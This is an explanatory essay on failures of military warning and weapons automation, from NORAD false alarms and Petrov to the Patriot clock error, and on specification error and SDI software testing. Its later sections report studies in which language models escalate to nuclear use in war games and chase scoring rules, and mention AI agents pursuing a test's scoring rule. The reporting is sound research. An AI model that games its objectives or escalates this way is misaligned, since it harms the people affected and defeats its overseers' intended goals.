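NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began to replace some zeros with twos. A single wrong digit, as in "002" or "200", turned a line test into an attack warning.

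SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. NORAD had no display of what it was sending out, so its staff could not see the false numbers. Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, different posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern that made sense for an attack.

By then SAC had ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure was already under way. Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warning reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again. This time the response did not escalate to a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning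 of a Missile Attack* (1980).

The June alarm is probably also the source of a well-known story about Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at 3 a.m. and eventually reported 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's overview dates this to November 1979, following the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House official. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and so does the number of missiles, which contains only the digits that the faulty message could produce.

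Investigators blamed the chip, although Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. The changes to the messages were useful whether or not the chip was at fault. Line checks no longer looked like attack warnings, and NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages. NORAD also added a check number calculated from the whole message, so that if a fault later changed a digit, the receiver's calculation would give a different result. SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any indication of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds under most conditions.

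### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

The best-known false alarm has the least official documentation. Most details come from interviews that Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, gave after the Cold War, and from the memoirs of his former commander, Yury Votintsev.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite registered bright flashes over an American missile base. It had probably detected sunlight reflected from high clouds while the satellite, the sun and the base were unusually aligned. The computer reported one launch and then four more, with its highest level of confidence. Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow. Specialists watching the satellite's pictures could not see a missile, but ground radars could not detect one until it came over the horizon several minutes later.

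Petrov reported that the alarm was false before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Neither reason proved that the alarm was false, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first at the enemy's command centres. No missiles arrived, and his superiors later reprimanded him for failing to complete his log. Whether Soviet leaders would have launched their own missiles on satellite data alone remains in dispute, so it isn't certain that Petrov prevented a war. But he did avoid endorsing a false warning to his superiors, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

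### Safeguards or luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the 1980 alarms had brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people correctly judged the machines' false information. Starting the bombers' engines only protected the aircraft, and senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before an attack. Brown reached much the same view of the 1979 alarm. There is good evidence for this reading, since in 1979 and 1980 officers recognised the error within minutes, mainly by comparing one source with another, as the designers had intended.

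Other officials were more concerned. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

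The political scientist Scott Sagan made the fullest case against the reassuring view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He examined the records of American nuclear forces to test whether good organisation could prevent serious accidents, or whether complex and closely linked systems would eventually produce them, as the sociologist Charles Perrow had argued. Sagan had expected to find that good organisation could prevent them, but he changed his mind after studying the records.

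One of his objections is that the same false alarm could have gone differently in other circumstances. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors detected no launches, so the contradiction was obvious. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, the direct feeds would have shown real launches alongside the false ones. Something close to this happened on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis and seventeen years before NORAD's exercise data reached its live screens. A radar station in New Jersey was running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. Operators reported a missile heading for Florida, and only the lack of an explosion showed that the report was false.

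Sagan also found unintended connections. Three days before the New Jersey alarm, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm at several bases. Someone had wired the alarm at Volk Field, Wisconsin, incorrectly, and the fault could have gone unnoticed for years if nothing had triggered it. The alarm gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

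There was a larger dependency between the two superpowers, because each could react to the other's precautions. SAC started the engines as a precaution, but Soviet officers watching from a distance could have mistaken this for preparation for an attack. American sensors would then have detected the Soviets' own precautions. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether such a chain reaction was possible, an unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

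There were too few alarms to show which of these readings is right. Four reached a threat assessment conference in 1979 and 1980, and all four ended harmlessly. If each had had a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of four harmless outcomes would still have been 66 per cent (0.9⁴). Even with a 50 per cent chance of disaster each time, it would have been one in sixteen. Nobody has shown that the real risk was anything like that high, but the argument that it was low has to rest on how the safeguards worked. Sagan's examples are mostly of safeguards that would have worked less well in a crisis. The senators wondered whether officers who were so good at dismissing false data could have recognised a real attack that came just after a false alarm.

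### Iran Air 655, 1988

The crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* were also checking a machine, the Aegis combat system, which connects radar, computers and missiles, but they made a mistake. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's investigation, used the ship's computer recordings to distinguish what Aegis displayed from what the crew believed.

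| | Aegis data | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, above 12,000 feet when the ship fired | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots, normal for a climbing airliner | Accelerating as if to attack |
| Identification signal | A civilian code | A military code at one point |
| Type of aircraft | No identification as a fighter | An Iranian F-14 fighter |

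The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to shoot. His crew radioed the aircraft several times and got no answer, but many of the calls were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Officers on a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, decided that the aircraft was not a threat. The *Vincennes* fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

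Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress and an expectation of attack had led some of the crew to distort the data without realising it. The mistaken military code probably came from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport. Aegis had the correct altitude but the crew didn't take it in, so this was not automation bias, in which people trust a machine over better evidence.

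The design still made the mistake easier. The large screens showed where an aircraft was but not its altitude, which appeared as a number on a small display. To see whether the aircraft was climbing, somebody had to remember the last number and compare it with the new one in the middle of a battle. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changes to the displays. Analysts later noticed another possible source of error. The system had changed the airliner's track number to match the one another ship was using, and the old number had passed to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked for the old track would have received that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's.

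### The Patriot clock, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery was protecting the area but never fired. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) investigated and traced the failure to the way the battery kept time.

After the Patriot's radar detected an object, the system calculated where it would be a moment later if it were a Scud. If the radar found the object in that area, called the range gate, the system tracked it. Otherwise, the system dismissed the first detection as false. At Dhahran, the radar searched the wrong area and found nothing, so the system dismissed a real Scud too quickly for anyone to check.

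The clock counted time in tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form. It is 0.000110011001100…, repeating forever, much as one third is 0.333… in decimal. The Patriot cut the number off after 23 binary places, which made it too small by about

0.000000095.

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, so the clock had counted

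100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second.

The accumulated error was therefore

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

In that time a Scud travels more than half a kilometre. GAO put the shift in the range gate at 687 metres.

The Patriot's 0.34-second timing error mattered because programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the software but not others, as the mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992. The radar only needed the time between two detections, so the error cancelled out when both times were wrong by the same amount. After the partial repair, the software subtracted a slightly wrong time from a nearly right one, and the error remained in the result.

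The army already knew about the drift. Israeli users had reported on 11 February that the range gate moved noticeably after eight hours of running. The army wrote new software within days and warned operators against very long running times, but did not tell them how many hours that meant. Restarting the system would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. A Patriot with a perfect clock might still have missed the Scud, but the drift prevented this one from attempting an interception.

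### Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot failed in the opposite way. On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, because its speed and descent matched the computer's broad description of one. The Patriot crew checked for a friendly identification signal and got none, probably because the Tornado's transmitter had failed. They also lacked a proper link to a headquarters with a fuller picture of the air traffic. A British board of inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

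The next day, an American F-16 pilot's instruments showed that a radar had locked onto his plane. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot system, and damaged it. On 2 April, Patriot units tracked a nonexistent Iraqi ballistic missile and shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the commander had only ordered the launchers to be ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once they were ready.

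A 2005 report on these incidents by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that Patriot crews lacked an adequate picture of the surrounding airspace. It also criticised operating Patriot largely automatically and training people to trust the software. Patriot's procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved about 41,000 allied flights and only nine ballistic missile attacks.

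With those numbers, even a very good classifier is dangerous. One that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for an enemy would still raise about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for aircraft with allied crews. The same classifier would look almost perfect in a test with equal numbers of missiles and aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

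### Which faults could return in a learned system?

These failures involve five kinds of fault. Most accidents had more than one, so the table lists the main fault first.

| Case | Faults |
|---|---|
| Moon echoes, 1960 | Wrong model of the world |
| Exercise data, 1979 | Wrong data |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Wrong data; display (NORAD could not see its own messages) |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Wrong model of the world |
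| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Display; rules of use |
| Patriot at Dhahran, 1991 | Arithmetic; rules of use |
| Patriot and friendly aircraft, 2003 | Wrong model of the world; wrong data; rules of use |

Only the Patriot's arithmetic fault would be unusual in the learned part of a system, because a neural network has no line of code in which a programmer multiplies a clock reading by a slightly wrong constant. But the network gets its data from ordinary software, which often does have such lines, so a drifting clock could still give a sound network a missile track that was half a kilometre off. Engineers could correct the Patriot error exactly once they found it, but a network that misjudges a certain kind of cloud has no equivalent line to correct. Developers have to retrain it or put a rule around it, then check that they haven't made it worse at something else.

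A wrong model of the world is the fault most likely to recur in AI systems. The programmers of 1960 apparently made no allowance for the moon. A learned system would have a similar gap wherever its training examples lacked something that turned up in use, a problem known as distribution shift. In 1981, GAO considered the faults of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but not two other alarms, which were set off by a falling rocket body in October 1979 and a Soviet training launch in March 1980. "No system can be built to cover all exceptions", it wrote. A learned system can cover more exceptions than a programmer could list, but only of the kinds found in its training data.

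There are no real examples of nuclear attack on which to train a warning system, so developers would have to use simulations. A simulation of this kind filled NORAD's screens in 1979, and a network trained on such exercises would probably have identified it as an attack with great confidence. The officers doubted it because the satellites and radars showed nothing, which they could see because SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data that did not pass through NORAD's computers. An AI system that combined all the sources into one assessment could remove that check, unless its designers kept the separate feeds and people continued to look at them.

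Machine-learning systems may also make errors that are harder to spot. In 1980 the false numbers were so erratic that experienced officers knew something was broken. A network trained to recognise attacks is more likely to produce false warnings that look plausible, as the exercise data did.

Faults in how data is displayed and used can recur without any change. The *Vincennes* crew had correct data, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to question a wrong label. People who use software that recommends targets today are in much the same position. If a strike it recommends goes wrong, the result alone won't show whether the AI misidentified the target, the database was out of date or an officer misread the screen. Fogarty could distinguish system error from crew error because Aegis had recorded its data second by second. An inquiry into AI-supported targeting would need a similar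 record of the input data, the model version, the recommendation on the screen and how long someone spent on it before approving.

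## Will the system pursue the goal its designers meant?

The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept incoming missiles, a goal its designers had stated correctly. A system can also cause a disaster by following its instructions exactly, if they leave out something that matters. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned about this in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959.

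### Wiener's war game

The journal *Science* printed the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Its main evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs score each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. A learning program also reviews finished games and changes the weights to favour whatever was associated with winning. Wiener wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, the checkers program could beat its programmer.

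He thought that learning machines might well come to control the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train one on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime, so the training would have to use war games. A war game needs rules for deciding who has won, and if these differ from what the country wants, the machine may learn a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

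Wiener argued that people need information as well as an off switch to stop a machine that is pursuing the wrong goal. He compared people without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense what position his body is in. If a machine acts faster than people can understand what it is doing, they may not realize that they should have stopped it until it has finished. He wrote that we had therefore better be quite sure, before the machine starts, that its purpose is the one we really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

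His other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner by filling his warehouses with unsellable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A person could follow the factory's pace, but the owner acts too late because the sales figures he needs arrive long after the bottles do. A slow machine can therefore cause the same trouble as a fast one if news of the harm arrives even more slowly.

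### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, disagreed with Wiener's use of it. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote in *Science* that September, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, unless it malfunctions, produces only what people put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. In later draft comments for an editor, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

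Samuel was right that the machine needs no will of its own, but neither of Wiener's examples depends on the machine having one. The factory makes too many bottles because its owner asked for as many as possible. Samuel was also right to look for the fault in people, since they wrote the bad objective and can change it.

Samuel's reply is weakest in its phrase about subsidiary intentions. Every move in a winning line of checkers follows from the rules and the program, yet Samuel could not foresee the line his program would play, or he would not have lost. Wiener argued that designers can know exactly what they put in and still not know in time what will come out. But his remedy requires more certainty than anyone can have, and he did not say how to check that a purpose is the right one, except by using our imagination.

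Samuel assumed that a programmer had written the rules by which a machine turns goals into actions, but this is no longer true of systems that learn most of their behaviour from examples. AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. In 2026 independent investigators linked an incident involving such agents to the pursuit of a test's scoring rule.

### Specification error

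The gap between the goal written into a system and the goal its designers had in mind is called specification error. To state it exactly, let L(a) be the total expected loss from an action a, counting everything the designers care about. Let M(a) be the loss that the system measures and tries to minimise. What remains is the unmeasured loss,

R(a) = L(a) − M(a).

Call the best action a\* and the action that the system chooses â. The system chose â because M(â) is no greater than M(a\*), and it follows that

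L(â) − L(a\*) ≤ R(â) − R(a\*).

The left side is the damage the specification error causes. The right side is the difference in unmeasured loss between the chosen action and the best one. If the unmeasured loss is the same whatever the system does, leaving it out does no damage, however large it is. A thermostat can ignore earthquakes, for example, because its actions don't affect them. Leaving out a loss is dangerous when the system's own actions can increase it.

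Suppose a city hires an operator to protect it from floods, and the operator's controller has a single instruction, to minimise expected flood damage in the city. A storm is coming in from the sea. The controller can leave it alone, seed it offshore so that some of the rain falls on the water, or seed it over the hills so that much of the rain falls in a valley outside the city. A flood would cost $1 billion in the city and $500 million in the valley. These numbers are invented, and real seeding is far less powerful.

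| Option | Chance of a city flood | Expected city damage ($ million) | Chance of a valley flood | Expected valley damage ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the storm alone | 10% | 100 | 2% | 10 | 110 |
| Seed offshore | 6% | 60 | 2% | 10 | 70 |
| Seed over the hills | 2% | 20 | 26% | 130 | 150 |

The controller seeds over the hills because that option has the lowest number, 20, in the only column it is given. The total is then $80 million worse than if it had seeded offshore, and $40 million worse than if it had done nothing. (The inequality allows for up to 130 − 10 = $120 million.) This can happen even if the weather model is perfect, so it is a different problem from an optimiser exploiting a model's errors. The city's records would show expected damage down by 80 per cent, so a controller that learned from them would seed over the hills again.

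### What a penalty for side effects can repair

An obvious repair is to charge the controller for what it does to other places. Suppose that seeding over the hills puts an extra 12 million cubic metres of rain into the valley, and the designers add a penalty of w dollars for each cubic metre. The three scores, in millions of dollars, become

leave alone: 100

seed offshore: 60

seed over the hills: 20 + 12w.

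The controller now seeds offshore whenever 20 + 12w is more than 60, so w must be above about 3.33. The true extra damage in the valley is $120 million, or $10 per cubic metre. The designers could therefore underestimate it by almost two-thirds and still get the right decision. This is an advantage of penalties, because a rough price is much easier to find than an exact one.

It works because the designers already knew about the valley. If they didn't, they might try a general penalty on any extra rain that the seeding causes outside the city. Seeding offshore drops 8 million cubic metres into the sea, where it does no harm, but the penalty counts it anyway:

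seed offshore: 60 + 8w

seed over the hills: 20 + 12w.

No value of w now makes the controller seed offshore, which is the right answer. Below about 6.67 it still seeds over the hills, and above that it leaves the storm alone. A high penalty prevents the worst outcome but allows $40 million in expected damage that offshore seeding would have avoided. That may be acceptable for a new system that nobody understands well.

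Neither penalty helps with a loss that the instruments miss. If the valley has no rain gauges and the hills block the radar, the controller may record no extra rain there. In that case, the score for seeding over the hills is 20 at any value of w. A loss can also come too late to be counted. A controller that turned the storm into mountain snow would look successful until the snow melted in spring, after the season's accounts had closed. A larger set of possible actions makes unrecorded losses more likely, because it gives the optimiser more ways to cause them.

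### Why weather and defence are harder

In the example, everyone agrees that floods are bad, and the only fault is that the designers forgot the valley. Suppose now that they include it, but the homes there are worth a tenth as much as before, so a flood would cost $50 million. The totals become 101, 61 and 33, and the controller again seeds over the hills, giving the valley a one-in-four chance of a flood. This time the total includes all the measured damage. The people in the valley would still say that it counts the wrong thing, since a flood disrupts their lives as much as anyone's, and adding sensors would not settle that disagreement.

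Such conflicts are common in weather control because neighbours share the same rain. A farmer may want a wet week when a festival organiser wants a dry one, and in a drought the valley might welcome the water that the penalty treats as harm. A global temperature target for climate intervention would have the same problem on a larger scale. The city could compensate the valley, which would be cheap with these numbers, but the valley would have to show that the seeding had brought the rain, and that is very hard.

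In defence, people mostly agree that the goal is to avoid war without giving up what the country would fight for, but exercises cannot be used to score it. An exercise usually begins with a crisis or a war already under way, and the umpires count ships sunk or territory held. If deterrence works, there are no such events to count. Real life gives no better data, because thirty years of peace do not show which decisions kept the peace. A designer also could not just write "avoid war" as the objective, since immediate surrender would meet it.

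The system therefore has to learn from a substitute, as Wiener expected. If an exercise awards points for territory and deducts none for deaths, R is very large, and the choice of action affects nearly all of it.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have recently watched large language models, the systems behind chatbots, play war games of roughly the kind Wiener imagined. These models learn from huge quantities of text, and nobody trained them to win the games. The experiments therefore test what models do with a goal described in words, and don't exactly reproduce Wiener's learning machine.

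The first large study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of eight invented countries. Most escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date. In 2025 Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of a much simpler game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or cheat. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this ruined them.

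Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, then moved to nuclear crises. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in all. Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do.
2. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time.
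3. The program compared the two actions. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap.
4. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which moved it one to three steps further up the scale. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.
5. If either side was ahead by 5 points of territory, it won. Otherwise play went on until a time limit.

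At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one threatened strategic strikes on the enemy's homeland in 76 per cent. The models differed considerably, and a deadline in the scenario greatly affected who won.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, with a deadline |
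|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but it used them in every game with one. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, and that the certainty of defeat could overcome this reluctance. He can't separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when losing badly.

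### How much of this was the game?

The scoring rule explains much of these results. A model gained territory by escalating more than its opponent, and won by gaining enough territory. The models took territory into account, as when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in one game that at +3.98 it was close to total victory. All 21 games had a winner, even those that reached all-out nuclear war, so Payne's rules could award the kind of nominal victory that Wiener described.

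Accidents also made the results more extreme, because they could only escalate an action. A side reached all-out war three times, twice because an accident escalated a less severe action that GPT-5.2 had chosen, in one case a final warning. The LessWrong forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions the design of this rule and the headlines it led to.

*Age of LLM* (2026) gives more direct evidence that rules matter. In this strategy game for language models, nuclear weapons decided all 18 matches under an early set of rules. The designers then made conquest by ordinary forces easier by halving the strength of each side's base, among other changes. Nuclear victories fell to 28 of the next 36 matches. The four conquests took 12 turns on average, against 19 for a nuclear win, so the models may have been neglecting a faster route. This is uncertain because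 the figures leave out failed attempts at conquest.

In other simulations the same kind of system has behaved differently. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes simulated crises in which nuclear use was usually limited. Most of the crises ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Payne's own games also show that the scoring rule alone doesn't determine how a system behaves. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory under the same scoring rule.

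Models may also respond differently to a game than to a request for real advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine models in the study took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. In that game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching wins outright at no risk. Some models still recommended launching far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English, although the payoffs and facts were the same. A rate measured in one language therefore can't be used to forecast even the same model's rate in another.

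The largest set of answers, about 380,000, comes from a test with no points to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, with different countries in the leading role, and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models threatened nuclear force much more often, in up to 22 per cent of answers.

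This seems to contradict Payne's 95 per cent, but Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. One of Payne's games contained about 31 choices on average, counting both sides. If each had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 per cent.

So about half of the games would have involved nuclear use even with models as restrained as these. The remaining difference could come from the scoring, the deadlines, one strike provoking another, or the choice of models. Nobody has run an experiment to separate these possible causes.

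A fixed list of options can be a specification error too. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, but the original questions had only let them choose between cooperating and not cooperating. The main results may therefore make some models look more hostile to arms control than they are.

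None of these studies can show whether the models are more dangerous than people, because people did not play the same games or answer the same questions. In an earlier study, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared the two in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that models were more aggressive than national security experts. However, those models were of the same generation as the ones Rivera and colleagues used.

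Payne doesn't expect a language model to launch anything. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is concerned that models already advise human strategists. There, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues measured may matter more than the average. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the five answers to 42 per cent of these questions included both a nuclear option and a non-nuclear one. An officer who asked once would see a single recommendation and a reason for it, with no sign that the next run might recommend the opposite.

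## Can such a system be tested before it is needed?

Jensen and colleagues measured how inconsistent their models were by asking every question five times. Engineers similarly gain confidence in most machines by running them repeatedly in the conditions they will meet. Nobody can test a defence against a large nuclear attack this way. In 1985 this led to a long public argument about whether people could ever trust a system whose first realistic test would also be its first use.

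The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) grew out of President Ronald Reagan's request in March 1983 for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Satellites and ground stations would detect Soviet missiles and destroy them during their flight of about 30 minutes. People could do very little in that time, so software would have to track the warheads, tell them from decoys, assign weapons to them and check which ones it had missed.

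David Parnas, a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft, sat on the panel that advised the Pentagon on computing for SDI. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. The essays were later published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

Computer scientists had already argued about this on a smaller scale in 1969, over a missile defence system called Safeguard. A group named Computer Professionals Against ABM (anti-ballistic missiles) doubted that its computers would work in a real attack. J. C. R. Licklider, who had run the Pentagon's early computing research, argued that programs of this kind become reliable only through use and gradual correction. The army opened Safeguard's single site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down the next year, so the system was never tested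 in a real attack.

### Parnas's case

Parnas began with a difference between software and most other engineering. If you put slightly more weight on a bridge, it bends slightly more, so an engineer who has tested it at several loads knows a good deal about the loads in between. Testing a program on several inputs gives no such assurance about the others, because changing one digit can send the program down a completely different path. Computer chips can also behave this way, but they consist largely of copies of a few small circuits, which engineers can test thoroughly. Software has little such repetition, so programmers work by trial and error, and their employers release a program once the rate of new errors has fallen to a level they can accept.

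SDI would remove the conditions that make trial and error work. Its designers would not know what they were designing for. A program that aims weapons relies on assumptions about its targets to decide how often to measure their position and which signals to ignore as noise. The Soviet Union could secretly change its missiles and decoys, even on the day of the attack. Designers also could not predict which satellites and communication links would still be working. Parnas had seen software cope with broken parts only when the failures were rare, predictable and unrelated to each other, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline was acceptable, all of which an attacker would try to prevent.

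Missile defence also lacked a realistic trial. Even a minor change to the software of a military aircraft requires tests on the ground and in the air, and faults still appear in combat. Programmers can often repair those faults. They travelled to navy ships by helicopter to correct software, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. But a missile attack would be over before they could find the fault.

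Some of Parnas's colleagues hoped to replace testing with mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. All the proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. He was more concerned that nobody could write a specification for SDI that was known to be right, so even a flawless proof might only show that the program met a wrong specification. He also knew of no way to prove that a program would give the right answers after an enemy had destroyed an unknown part of its equipment.

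He expected no more from artificial intelligence, which in 1985 often meant rules of thumb copied from human experts. Developers added a rule whenever they found a case the existing rules did not cover, which made the program hard to understand or predict. "One never knows when the program will fail," he wrote. There were also no experts to copy, since nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

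### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, drafted several replies in *Computing for SDI* (McCarthy, 1985). He wrote that no law of computer science stops people from verifying even the most complex program. Physicists had not yet chosen the sensors and weapons, he said, so nobody knew what the software would have to do, and the common estimate of 10 million instructions was a guess. He added that engineers already wrote code for emergencies too dangerous to stage, and that they could test it in simulations harsher than reality and prove parts of it correct. He also argued that the enemy's decoys would depend on programs that were hard to debug, and that a defence could deter an attack without being perfect.

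His main example was the software that AT&T used to switch American telephone calls electronically. He wrote that it was about as long as the SDI program and had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. A second draft, *Statement on SDI* (McCarthy, August 1985), gave its length as nearly 50 million lines, so he does not seem to have been sure of the details. In a letter to Congress, engineers at AT&T's own laboratories said that new equipment rarely performed reliably when it first joined the network, despite rigorous tests (quoted in Adams, 1990, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*). Telephone traffic is also fairly predictable, and a caller who gets cut off can dial again.

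McCarthy took a different approach in another draft of the statement (McCarthy, December 1985), asking what share of the failures in earlier large systems came from software. He thought that the share was small and that hardware caused most delays and extra costs, which would leave plenty of money for better software if SDI needed it. It was a good question, but he admitted that his answer rested on impressions from newspapers and that he had written it before it occurred to him to do a survey. More money would pay for more programmers and simulations, but not for a realistic attack to test the system against.

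McCarthy was right that no theorem rules out a reliable program of any given length, although some of SDI's critics wrote as if one did. Parnas's central claim was that people deciding whether to give up their nuclear deterrent would have no way to know whether the program was correct, because nobody could verify it by actual use. He made this argument most clearly in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986).

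### A looser design

The panel that Parnas had left published its own report that December. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that SDI's software would be within reach of technology that could be developed in the next several years. Like Parnas, the panel expected any program of that size to contain errors, accepted that a full test was impossible without a war, and didn't think that proofs or AI would be enough by themselves. It also considered the contractor designs it had seen infeasible. The contractors had started with sensors and weapons and treated the coordinating software as an extra, at less than 5 per cent of the total cost.

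The panel wanted to redesign the system so that its software would be manageable. In the contractors' designs, each sensor and weapon drew on a shared picture of the whole attack. The panel preferred small groups of satellites that could fight largely on their own and coordinate with other groups when possible. Two groups would sometimes waste shots on the same warhead, but the panel estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent in such cases. Giving up tight coordination would make the software simpler and let engineers test one group at a time. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* likewise favours many small, separate programs, on the grounds that such a system is less vulnerable to catastrophic failure.

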